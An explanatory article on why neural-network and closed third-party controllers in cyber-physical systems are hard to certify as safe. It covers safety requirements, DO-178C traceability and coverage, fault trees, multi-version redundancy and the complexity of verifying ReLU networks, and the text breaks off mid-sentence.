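# Why Neural-Network and Third-Party Black-Box Controllers Are Hard to Certify as Safe in Cyber-Physical Systems

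## Controllers, safety requirements and the evidence a certificate needs

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and act on a physical process. Examples include cars, aircraft, robots, power plants and hospital infusion pumps. The part of the software that chooses the actions is the controller. Engineers call the physical process the plant, even when it is a car or a satellite. Because a wrong command can injure people, companies in many industries are not allowed to put such a system into service until it is certified, which means that an authority or an assessor has formally accepted the evidence that it meets the safety rules.

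Many classical controllers are short sets of equations that an engineer can analyse on paper. Newer controllers often can't be analysed this way. Some are neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of numerical weights set by training. Others are products whose suppliers don't disclose the design. Both kinds may perform better than the controllers they replace, but they can leave the integrator, the company that builds the whole system and is responsible for its safety, without the evidence that certification requires.

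### The feedback loop in a cruise-control example

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the state of the plant, x. The controller computes a command, u, the plant responds, and the sensors measure again. In symbols:

ẋ = f(x, u),  u = π(x)

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f describes the plant's physics, and π is the controller, whether designed, trained or bought.

A convenient example comes from Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the record of a yearly friendly competition among software tools that try to prove neural-network control systems safe. One of its 12 benchmark problems is adaptive cruise control, in which a car holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead. The state consists of six numbers, the position, speed and acceleration of each car. Both cars obey the same equations, with position p, speed v,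 acceleration a and commanded acceleration c:

ṗ = v,  v̇ = a,  ȧ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

The last term represents air drag. Because of the factor of 2, the car's actual acceleration takes about half a second to come close to the commanded one. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons each computes c for the following car. Every 0.1 s, the network receives the set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap (1.4 s), the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and returns a single value for c.

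The requirement is that the gap never falls below 10 m + 1.4 s × the follower's speed, or 52 m at 30 m/s. At the start, the lead car is 79 to 100 m ahead and travels at slightly over 32 m/s, while the follower travels at slightly over 30 m/s. The lead car then suddenly slows, with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s², and the requirement must hold for the next 5 s. Sasaki and colleagues describe this as a check for a collision, but the formal condition is stricter, because a car 51 m behind at 30 m/s violates it without colliding.

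With drag left out, these equations give generous margins. If the follower held its speed, the gap would shrink in the worst case from 79 m to about 67 m, leaving some 15 m to spare. A network that wrongly kept commanding an acceleration of 1 m/s² would use up that margin before the 5 s were over. The car has enough braking power, so a safety proof has to rule out a bad command from the network in any state the car can get into.

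### What a safety requirement covers

A safety requirement is a statement that the system never enters a defined set of unsafe states, or enters it with at most a stated probability. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) distinguishes safety requirements from performance requirements. It sorts the states of a plant into operational states, which the application needs, mishap states, in which damage or injury occurs, and hazardous states, which are neither. Its safety specifications exclude the mishap states, and its performance specifications cover things such as response time and how closely the plant tracks its set point. For the cruise control, staying near 30 m/s is a performance requirement and keeping the gap is a safety requirement, and meeting one is not evidence that the controller meets the other.

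The version with a probability becomes necessary when the disturbances have no firm limit. Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2021), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider the probability that the state lies in the unsafe set at any step from 0 to N, and they set a maximum tolerable value for it, ρ:

P( x(k) is unsafe for some k in 0, …, N ) ≤ ρ

A follow-up paper, *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021), also uses two cars as its example, but the lead car's speed changes at every step by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution. Because this distribution gives a jump of any size some probability, however tiny, no controller can guarantee that the cars never get too close. The engineer therefore has to specify an acceptable probability of that happening.

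An open-loop property is a claim about the controller's output for given inputs at one instant, for example "whenever the gap is under 60 m and closing, the network commands braking". A closed-loop property, such as the 52 m gap requirement, is a claim about how the controller and plant behave together over time. An engineer needs only π to check an open-loop property, but needs both π and f to check a closed-loop one. A network can satisfy the open-loop property and still violate the gap requirement because it brakes too gently. It may also give absurd outputs and still meet the gap requirement, if the car never reaches the situations that produce them.

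Another of the ARCH benchmarks shows how much a controller's safety depends on the plant. It models an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which nine small networks issue climb and descent advisories to a pilot, one every second. The pilot is part of the plant and may follow an advisory with any of several accelerations. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, the verification tool CORA proved that it stays clear of the other aircraft if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. CORA found a violation when the same networks were paired with a pilot who always picks the worst acceleration.

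### Proof, testing and development process

Verification means producing evidence that a requirement holds. A controller is unverified if it lacks evidence as strong as the safety requirement demands, even if it is safe and has been tested. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives an example from aviation, where the DO-178B standard (since replaced by DO-178C) graded airborne software by how critical it was. The autopilot is certified to Level A, the highest, but the flight guidance system that steers it is so complex that its developers can reach only Level C. Although the guidance system has plenty of evidence behind it, it is still unverified because the flight control system as a whole must meet Level A.

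The evidence comes in three main kinds. One is a proof, a mathematical argument that covers every state and disturbance the model allows. For the cruise control, it would cover all starting gaps between 79 and 100 m, including the infinitely many that no test driver will try.

Testing means running the system, on the road or in simulation, and observing what happens. On most of the ARCH benchmarks, CORA tests before it tries to prove the requirement. It first simulates random runs to look for a violation, because one is enough to refute the requirement. Ordinary simulation contains numerical error, so CORA rechecks a violating run with rigorous methods. If no run fails, it attempts a proof, because even a thousand good runs would not prove that the requirement always holds. Those runs may justify a claim about probability if the tester chose them suitably.

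Evidence about the development process is less direct. The developer shows that competent people wrote, reviewed and tested the software by a disciplined method, with records that link each piece of code to a requirement. This is the core of the DO-178B standard. Researchers who studied alternatives to it for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, between 2011 and 2014 described compliance as generally costly, but credited the standard with helping to produce high-integrity software with excellent operating histories. Nobody has fully explained why a careful process yields safe software, but decades of flight experience are some evidence that it does.

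A controller can have one of these kinds of evidence and lack another. In his slides *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, the computer scientist John Rushby discussed adaptive flight controllers, which adjust their own parameters in flight. He noted that a colleague had machine-checked proofs of properties of one such design, but its implementation was not deterministic and did not comply with the process rules of DO-178B.

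### "High-performance but unverified"

Engineers faced this gap long before they used neural networks in control loops. In a 1995 report, Sha and colleagues introduced the Simplex architecture, a software design for factories and defence systems whose owners wanted newer control software or third-party components but did not dare install them. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gave the design its best-known form. Sha's doctoral student Tanya Crenshaw described it in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008) as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. She wrote that many subsystems divide this way, into an algorithm simple enough to verify and another with more desirable features that is too complicated to verify.

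Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo adopted this vocabulary in their sandboxing paper, presented at a conference in 2019 and posted online in 2021. They wrote of "high performance, but unverified controllers" and gave deep neural networks and third-party black-box controllers as the two examples. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, still call a neural network the high-performance controller of a pendulum and of a small rover, and they treat such components as untrustworthy by definition.

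In the strict sense used here, a black-box controller is one whose internals the assessor cannot inspect. Many neural networks can be fully inspected, even though people often call them black boxes. The ARCH networks, for example, are public, so anyone can download the weights and compute the exact output for any input. It is much harder to reason about all the inputs at once, over many steps in which the controller and the physical system affect each other. In one ARCH benchmark, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons steers a spacecraft towards another, and for 40 s its speed must stay under a limit that depends on the distance between them. CORA computes a set that is certain to contain every state the spacecraft can reach. After 95 s of computing, that set had grown too large to show whether the requirement held, so the result was "unknown", although the simulated runs looked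 stable. The same tool proved the cruise-control requirement in about 3 s.

A supplier's controller may be hard to certify simply because the supplier won't disclose the code, even if it is a textbook algorithm of a few dozen lines that any engineer could verify in a week. Sha and colleagues retold an anecdote about a factory that already ran controllers from five vendors, each with its own programming interface. When an old machine failed, the best replacement came from yet another vendor. It was faster and more reliable but came with another proprietary computing environment. The staff could not predict its effects on timing, so the only safe way to install it was to test it extensively while the factory was shut down. Integration cost several times the price of the machine.

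Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo assume that nobody knows what the unverified controller will do in a given state until the system reaches it, and that the controller may act differently in the same state at another time. Otherwise, they note, one might be able to verify the controller and would not need to guard it. This assumption fits a supplier's closed controller better than a neural network with fixed weights, whose owner can compute its response to any state in advance. Faster proof tools may make such a network verifiable, but they don't help an integrator who has no access to the controller's internals. A closed neural network from a supplier is both hard to verify and unavailable for inspection.

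### What the performance is worth

Engineers wanted better control before machine learning. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller can deliver optimised control over a wide range of conditions and is far more complex than the secondary controller, which is based on control laws from the Boeing 747. For learned controllers, the clearest public performance figures come from drone racing, where pilots fly near the physical limits of the machine and are judged on time.

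The conventional control method for drones is model predictive control. At each step, the computer uses a model of the drone to predict its motion a short way ahead, picks the best series of commands, carries out the first and starts again. *On Your Own* (2025), a paper on racing drones, describes such methods as often at the core of the control loop. The newer method is reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error, usually in simulation, to collect a numerical reward.

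In 2023 a drone called Swift, which learned to fly in this way, won 15 of 25 races against human champions, according to Michigan Public's (2023) report on the study in *Nature*. By 2026 the method had become standard. *MonoRace* (2026), which describes the winner of a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi, traces the field's progress from trajectory tracking through model predictive control to neural networks trained with reinforcement learning, which it calls the state of the art. In January 2026, however, the human champion Minchan Kim narrowly beat an AI drone in the Abu Dhabi final, according to tbreak's *Man vs Machine*, while the fastest lap by an autonomous drone stood at 12.032 s.

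These results compare machines with people, and they reflect the cameras and estimation software as well as the controller. They do not compare a network with a predictive controller on the same drone. Still, specialists who race drones for prizes have moved to networks, which is good evidence that networks fly faster.

Winning a drone race is much weaker evidence of a controller's safety than of its performance. According to the European Space Agency, Robin Ferede's team at TU Delft, which developed a race-winning network, first trained networks to copy a mathematically optimal solution. These worked perfectly in simulation but crashed the real drone. "No matter how much we improved the model, this reality gap always remained," Ferede said, and the team turned to reinforcement learning. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and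 colleagues, 2026) reports that racing networks trained with this method in specific environments often crash immediately in configurations they have not met before, so an assessor can infer little about a controller's safety on one track from a record lap on another.

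## How a safety argument is built and where an unverified controller breaks it

For conventional software, a safety argument is a chain of documents that starts with a possible accident and ends with test results. In civil aviation, the software part of the chain follows DO-178C, which the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, accept. An assessor can read the chain downward, from a hazard to the code that should prevent it, or upward, from the reliability of each component to the safety of the whole aircraft. An unverified controller makes the chain hard to follow in either direction.

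### From a hazard to tested code

Engineers start by listing the aircraft's functions and the ways each can fail, then grade each failure by its effect. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives a notional list for an aircraft that lands by camera. A wrong pitch angle is catastrophic, so its probability may not exceed 10⁻⁹ per approach. A neural network performs only one function on the list, detecting the runway, and failure to do so is a major failure with a limit of 10⁻⁴. In this design, conventional systems monitor the network, which does not operate the controls. The grade determines the software level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and the level determines how much evidence the developer must produce.

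If DO-178C applied to the cruise control from the ARCH competition, and a programmer had written the controller by hand, part of the chain might look like this:

- Hazard: the car runs into the car ahead.
- System requirement: the gap never falls below 10 m + 1.4 s × the car's own speed.
- High-level requirement on the controller: if the gap is within 10 m of that limit, or the distance sensor has failed, command a deceleration of 3 m/s².
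- Low-level requirement: the same rule in named variables, detailed enough to program from.
- Code: `if margin < 10 or sensor_failed then c := -3`
- Tests: cases that testers derive from the requirements, with their results.

Trace records link each item to its neighbours. Durand and colleagues explain that an assessor can use these records to confirm that the code fulfils every requirement and that every part of the code corresponds to a requirement.

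Tests alone can't confirm that a program contains no unnecessary code. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that tests written from requirements may never run code that no requirement calls for. Developers therefore measure structural coverage, the share of the code that these tests run. Code that the tests don't run is a sign of a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

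The line of code above has the form "A or B". A tester could run it once with A true and B false, making the decision true, and once with both false, making it false. But both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten B, the sensor check. MC/DC requires another test, with A false and B true, which exposes the omission. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues describe five avionics units whose Level A software included expressions with more than 36 conditions. With 36 independent conditions, a tester would need 37 tests for MC/DC and about 69 billion for every combination.

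### What a trained network removes from the chain

The hazard and the system requirement are the same for a trained controller as for a hand-written one. The problem lies in the more detailed requirements, which would normally state what the controller must do in each situation. The developer of a neural network instead supplies examples to imitate or a reward to maximise, and what the network should do "emerges implicitly from training", according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer).

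A reward is a poor substitute for a requirement because it allows safety violations to be traded for better performance. Suppose that the cruise control loses (v − 30)² points at every step, where v is its speed in m/s, and 1,000 points if it ever breaks the gap limit. Driving at 29 m/s for one step loses one point. A more aggressive style that avoids this loss but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the limit loses 0.1 points on average, so training favours the aggressive style. The developer can raise the penalty to a billion points, but a small enough risk would still be outweighed by the points gained, and the penalty has no effect if the dangerous situations never come up in training.

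Traceability fails next. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map a network's weights to specific functions. Durand and colleagues add that different inputs activate different parts of a network, so nobody can say what a single weight contributes in general. One could trace the training data to requirements instead. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and the company Daedalean, describe a development process along these lines, with separate steps for data management and the verification of learning. But even if a record shows that a data set covers night landings, an assessor cannot tell from it which weights handle them, or whether any do.

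Dmitriev and colleagues propose a workaround in which the trained network itself serves as the low-level requirement. The code that multiplies and adds the weights then traces perfectly to the network, but nobody can tell by reading the network whether it meets the high-level requirement. At Level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the developer does not have to show that it does. This is a legitimate reading of the standard, but it works only because failures of Level D software have minor effects.

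Structural coverage can be achieved for a network, but it means almost nothing. The program that runs a network is a loop. For each neuron, it multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. Engineers call the last step a ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Consider a tiny cruise controller with three such neurons, where m is the distance left before the gap limit, in metres, and r is the closing speed in m/s:

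h₁ = max(0, 10 − m),  h₂ = max(0, r),  h₃ = max(0, r − 8)

c = −0.2h₁ − 0.5h₂ + h₃

A tester tries m = 20 and r = 2. The neurons output 0, 2 and 0, and the command is −1 m/s², which is sensible, gentle braking. This one test runs every statement in the loop. The only decision that depends on the data is whether the sum is negative, which is true for h₁ and h₃ and false for h₂. Because that decision contains only one condition, the test also achieves full MC/DC, the Level A criterion. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one randomly picked input covered 100% of a network's code.

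But at m = 20 and r = 20, the command is −10 + 12 = +2 m/s², so the car accelerates towards a vehicle it is already approaching at 20 m/s. The fault lies in the sizes of two of the network's weights, whereas a hand-written program would probably have a separate branch for speeding up when closing faster than 16 m/s, and the coverage report would show that no test had run it.

Stricter test criteria don't necessarily help. A tester could require every neuron to be seen both on and off, but two tests satisfy this, one with m = 5 and r = 10 (command −4) and one with m = 20 and r = −1 (command 0), and both results look right. Testing every on-off pattern could also miss the fault, because the pattern at r = 20 is the same as at r = 10, where the car brakes. The ARCH cruise control also has far too many patterns to try. Its 100 neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, although many can't occur.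 An engineer can find the fault in a three-neuron network by reading the weights, but can't realistically check 100 neurons that way.

How much this matters depends on the software level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* concludes that a network can meet all the Level D objectives. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends the analysis to Level C. Of the 23 additional objectives it examines, the developers met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the network model instead of the final program, and justified 5 with evidence about the system's architecture instead of the network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not currently accept machine learning at Levels A and B.

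### Turning "never collide" into a requirement on one command

Some of the difficulty comes from the task rather than the network. The high-level requirement in the list above was easy to write, but it doesn't prevent collisions. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s and comes up behind one doing a steady 10 m/s. The requirement takes effect when the gap is 62 m. Braking at 3 m/s², the car closes the gap by 20² / (2 × 3) = 67 m before it slows to 10 m/s, so it meets the requirement but still crashes.

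A better requirement starts from stopping distances. If the follower travels at speed v and can brake at b, and the lead car travels at w and might brake at B, the follower can always stop in time provided that the gap g satisfies:

g > v²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

This assumes that the lead car can brake at least as hard as the follower and is going no faster. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the follower brakes at b = 6 m/s² and the lead car at B = 8 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 19 m. The half-second lag in the ARCH car's response adds about 14 m, for a total of 33 m. If worn tyres reduce b to 5 m/s², the total becomes 48 m.

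The engineer can now require that no single command set an acceleration that would leave the car with less than this distance 0.1 s later, when the next command is due. If every command meets this requirement, the car can always avoid a crash by braking hard, and it never hits the one ahead. The requirement sets an upper limit on c that changes with the gap, both speeds and the current acceleration. To derive this limit, the engineer had to work out which states still leave a way to avoid a crash. For two cars on a straight road, this takes a page of algebra, but for an aircraft in turbulence it may be as hard as designing the controller.

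The requirement is also reliable only if the assumptions about braking are correct, and in some situations no controller can avoid a collision. If another driver cuts in 5 m ahead and brakes, for example, no command can prevent one. The requirement therefore has to change from "never collide" to "never collide, provided that other drivers do not do the following", and somebody has to justify the list of exceptions.

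The inputs so far have been numbers with a clear meaning, such as a distance. If a camera replaces the distance sensor, the input is an image, which is about six million numbers for a two-megapixel colour camera. The requirement would have to begin "for every image that shows a car less than 40 m ahead", and nobody has a formula that identifies those images. Verification tools usually check small changes to the pixels of a given image instead. Durand and colleagues note that such changes can represent realistic sensor errors but not changes in brightness, saturation or scale. Other researchers use a mathematical model of the camera. In practice, developers describe the operating conditions in words, such as weather, time of day and type of runway, and collect labelled images to represent them. Correct behaviour is then precisely defined only for the images in the collection.

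### A fault tree with an unknown in it

The upward argument starts with component failures and ends with the probability of an accident. For large aircraft, the usual limit for each catastrophic failure condition is one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains this figure as an overall objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours from all systems, divided among an assumed 100 conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

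Engineers check the limit with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that produce it. When either of two failures is enough, their probabilities roughly add. When both must happen, the probabilities multiply, provided that the failures are independent. Take an aircraft that crashes if its controller issues a dangerous command and a protective component fails to stop it. With other causes left out:

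P(crash) = P(dangerous command) × P(protection fails to stop it) ≤ 10⁻⁹ per hour

If the developer can defend a figure of 10⁻⁵ dangerous commands per hour, the protection may miss 1 in 10,000 of them. At 10⁻³ per hour, it may miss only 1 in a million. If the developer has no defensible figure, the analyst has to assume that the controller may be issuing dangerous commands all the time. The first factor then becomes 1, and the protection alone has to achieve 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing can't support the claim for the network either, because demonstrating such low rates takes an impractical number of hours.

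Conventional software has no measured failure rate either. Hayhurst and colleagues write that the statistical quality methods that work for physical devices do not apply to software. Aviation engineers instead accept compliance with the objectives for the assigned software level as evidence. An unverified controller lacks both a measured failure rate and evidence of this compliance.

An FAA circular, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), stated the principle that a single failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing. Its replacement, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), still refers to a "no-single-failure requirement". If the analyst assumes that the controller will issue dangerous commands, a single fault in the protection is enough to cause a crash. The protection therefore needs its own redundancy and Level A evidence, so an integrator who buys a better controller also has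 to build a backup at least as trustworthy as the old controller.

### Contracts between components

Engineers who can't analyse a whole system at once often use assume-guarantee reasoning. They give each component a contract, which states what the component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees. In the cruise control, the brakes might guarantee to come close to the commanded deceleration within a second, assuming that commands stay between −6 and +2 m/s². The controller might guarantee to respect the limit derived from the stopping distances, assuming that the measured gap is correct to within 1 m. The engineers then check that the guarantees of some components cover the assumptions of the others, and that the guarantees together imply the safety requirement. They can later replace a component with another that meets the same contract without reanalysing the whole system.

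An unverified controller comes with no guarantee about which commands it will issue. For a known controller π, engineers have to show that the system stays safe when u = π(x), so they consider only one command in each state. Without a guarantee, they have to show that the system stays safe under every sequence of commands from U, the set of all commands the controller could issue.

This is false for the bare cruise control. Suppose commands are limited to between −6 and +2 m/s², and the network commands +2 while the lead car slows at 2 m/s², as in the ARCH benchmark. If the cars start 79 m apart, they collide after about 7 s. The integrator has to add a component that can overrule the network. Its contract is that the plant never receives a command above the safe limit, whatever the network does. The component has to be able to compute that limit, so somebody still has to work out which commands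 are safe, even if the integrator leaves the network unspecified.

A safety argument must also cover more than each command the controller could issue. Software that takes too much processor time can delay the component that is supposed to overrule it, even if its commands are harmless. A controller that switches between braking and accelerating ten times a second may wear out the brakes and invalidate the assumption that b is 6 m/s². Integrators need partitioning, which Dmitriev and colleagues describe as isolating components of different software levels from each other. Integrators may also need to limit how quickly commands can change. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists partitioning among the architectural considerations in DO-178C, along with safety monitoring and "multiple-version dissimilar software".

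### Whether several networks can check each other

If the fault tree shows that one network fails too often, the obvious remedy is multiple-version software, in which two or three networks developed by different teams vote. If their failures were independent, two components that each fail in 3 of 100,000 hours would fail together in 9 of 10 billion hours, just inside the limit.

Redundancy works well against hardware wear because separate parts wear out largely independently. The same can't be assumed of design faults. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests.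 The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 inputs with joint failures, based on the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report.

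Some pairs of versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and version 20, from California, failed 936 times. Independent programs with those failure rates would have failed together about twice in a million runs, but these two did so 325 times. Version 7 failed on only 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14 also failed on all 71. A voter comparing those three versions would have had no fully correct answer to choose on any of those inputs.

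Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of a computer. More than one programmer overlooked that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed the first mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second to a poor understanding of geometry. They did not blame the specification, which they had refined after an earlier experiment.

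A theory by Eckhardt and Lee, which *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises, puts the cause in the inputs. Some are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x, and let E denote the average over all inputs. Then two separately written versions fail together with probability:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose each version fails on a tenth of the hardest 1% of inputs and never elsewhere. Each then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but the actual rate is once in 10,000.

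Knight and Leveson's result concerns one small program, and they concluded only that the gain from multiple versions may be smaller than independence predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. Defenders of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misrepresented their work. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a later partial replication by Hatton also found no independence, though Hatton argued that several versions could still bring useful gains. Anyone who relies on that gain in a safety argument has to establish how large it is. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that matter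 here.

Neural networks have more in common than programs written by different people. They often learn from the same data, with the same wrong labels and missing situations, and receive the same camera image. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) measured how strongly the failures of image-recognition networks correlate, then trained networks to fail on different inputs. Among inputs with similar uncertainty, a correlation of 0.07 remained, which is still too high to assume independence, according to the paper.

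Even a correlation of 0.07 greatly increases the chance of a joint failure. If two components each fail with a small probability p, the probability that both fail is about p² + 0.07p, and the last term dominates. With p = 3 × 10⁻⁵, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 2,000 times the limit. The additional network has reduced the failure rate by a factor of 14, whereas it would have reduced it by a factor of more than 30,000 if the failures were independent. The calculation assumes that a correlation measured on image classification also applies to rare failures in a controller. It might be lower there, but the integrator would have to show that it is.

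Newer work offers better ways to measure the shortfall, but not yet a way to remove it. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) presents itself as a starting point for measuring such correlations. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which studies programs written by language models, proposes "redundancy effectiveness", the gain from voting divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. This measure is sensible for ordinary software, but the pair of networks above would score 93% on it and still miss the aviation limit by a factor of more than 2,000.

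Making the networks more different also complicates the vote. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) points out that comparing two identical networks reveals only random hardware errors, since both repeat any mistake learned in training. Comparing different networks can expose these mistakes, but the result may be "undecided". In a controller, two good networks may disagree without either being wrong. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average of their commands leads straight into it.

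Detecting a disagreement between redundant programs is useful when the system has a safe state to enter. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway installation that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed, and the flap control of the Airbus A310, which could disconnect because the crew had backup procedures for landing without it. An aircraft whose main flight controllers disagree can't stop in midair, so it needs a verified backup controller.

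## Proving properties of the neural network by itself

Coverage tests passed the three-neuron cruise controller even though it speeds up when closing on another car at 20 m/s. A mathematical proof would have exposed the fault. The simplest properties to prove are open-loop ones, which leave out the plant. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial by developers of the leading verification tool, write the task as:

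F(x) > 0 for all x in B

Here B is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. F is the network followed by a short calculation whose result is positive when the output is allowed. For the cruise controller, B might cover 10 to 20 m of distance left before the gap limit and closing speeds of −4 to 12 m/s. The property might be that the commanded acceleration c stays below 0.1 m/s², so F = 0.1 − c.

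### Why n neurons can mean 2ⁿ cases

A ReLU network with k layers computes its output y from its input x like this:

h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁),  h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂),  …,  y = W_k h_(k−1) + b_k

Each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of constants, and the maximum applies to each neuron separately. A neuron is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the maxima disappear and y is a linear function of x, so linear programming, a standard and fast method, can find the worst output for that pattern.

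Checking every pattern is difficult because n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ of them. The cruise controller has eight patterns, two of which can't occur because a closing speed above 8 m/s is also above zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks with 300 neurons each, which can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. They found that checking patterns one by one is practical only for very small networks.

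### What NP-completeness implies

A cleverer method could skip most of the patterns, but probably no method can do so for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input leads to a forbidden output. Every known method of solving such a problem takes exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

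The proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Let each variable be an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not c" is then 1 − c, and one ReLU neuron can evaluate the clause:

t = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If one, two or three parts of the clause are true, the sum in the inner brackets is at least 1, so the ReLU's maximum is 0 and t is 1. If no part is true, t is 0. The network's output is the sum of t over all the clauses. With 50 clauses, the output can reach 50 only if some choice of values satisfies the whole formula. A tool that could quickly prove that the output always stays below 50, or find an exception, would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

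A box that includes 0 and 1 also includes 0.5, so the paper adds a check meant to keep each input a within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. The check computes max(0, ε − a) + max(0, a − 1 + ε) and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, it doesn't work, because a = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. The theorem still holds because the check is easy to fix. Requiring a − max(0, 2a − 1) to equal zero excludes every value between 0 and 1, because the expression is zero at both ends and positive in between.

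The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, including those built to encode a puzzle. Trained networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' tool could ignore many of the neurons during its search. Their 300-neuron networks, which come from an aircraft collision-avoidance prototype, are still a standard test in a yearly contest among verification tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original runs took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In the 2025 contest, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds each. The contest also includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and three tools solved all of them.

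Ordinary networks can be hard to verify too. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. On a benchmark made with it, the best tool settled 78% of the questions and the second-best settled 35%. Proof time therefore depends on a network's structure as well as the function it computes, so a developer who retrains a controller can't be sure that the tool that verified the last version will finish verifying the new one. The slides for *Clip-and-Verify* by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, which present a way to speed up the leading tool, still describe formal verification as "NP-complete and slow".

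### Bounds, straight lines and splitting

Modern tools avoid most of the patterns by computing limits on the output instead of its exact range. The crudest way is interval propagation, which keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. Take a network with two neurons and one input between −1 and 1:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation puts y between 0 and 2. But y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. The bound is too loose because the method does not account for both neurons depending on the same x, which prevents them from both being large. Splitting the box at zero fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and y lies between 0 and 1. For negative x, the first neuron is off and y has the same bounds, so the two halves together give the true range.

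Linear relaxation gets the same answer without a split. If a neuron's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper line is (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When the tool adds them, x cancels and the sum is 1, which is the true maximum. Intervals can't cancel this way because they contain no x.

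Larger networks usually need both techniques, and the cruise controller is already an example. With at least 10 m to spare, its first neuron is off, which leaves

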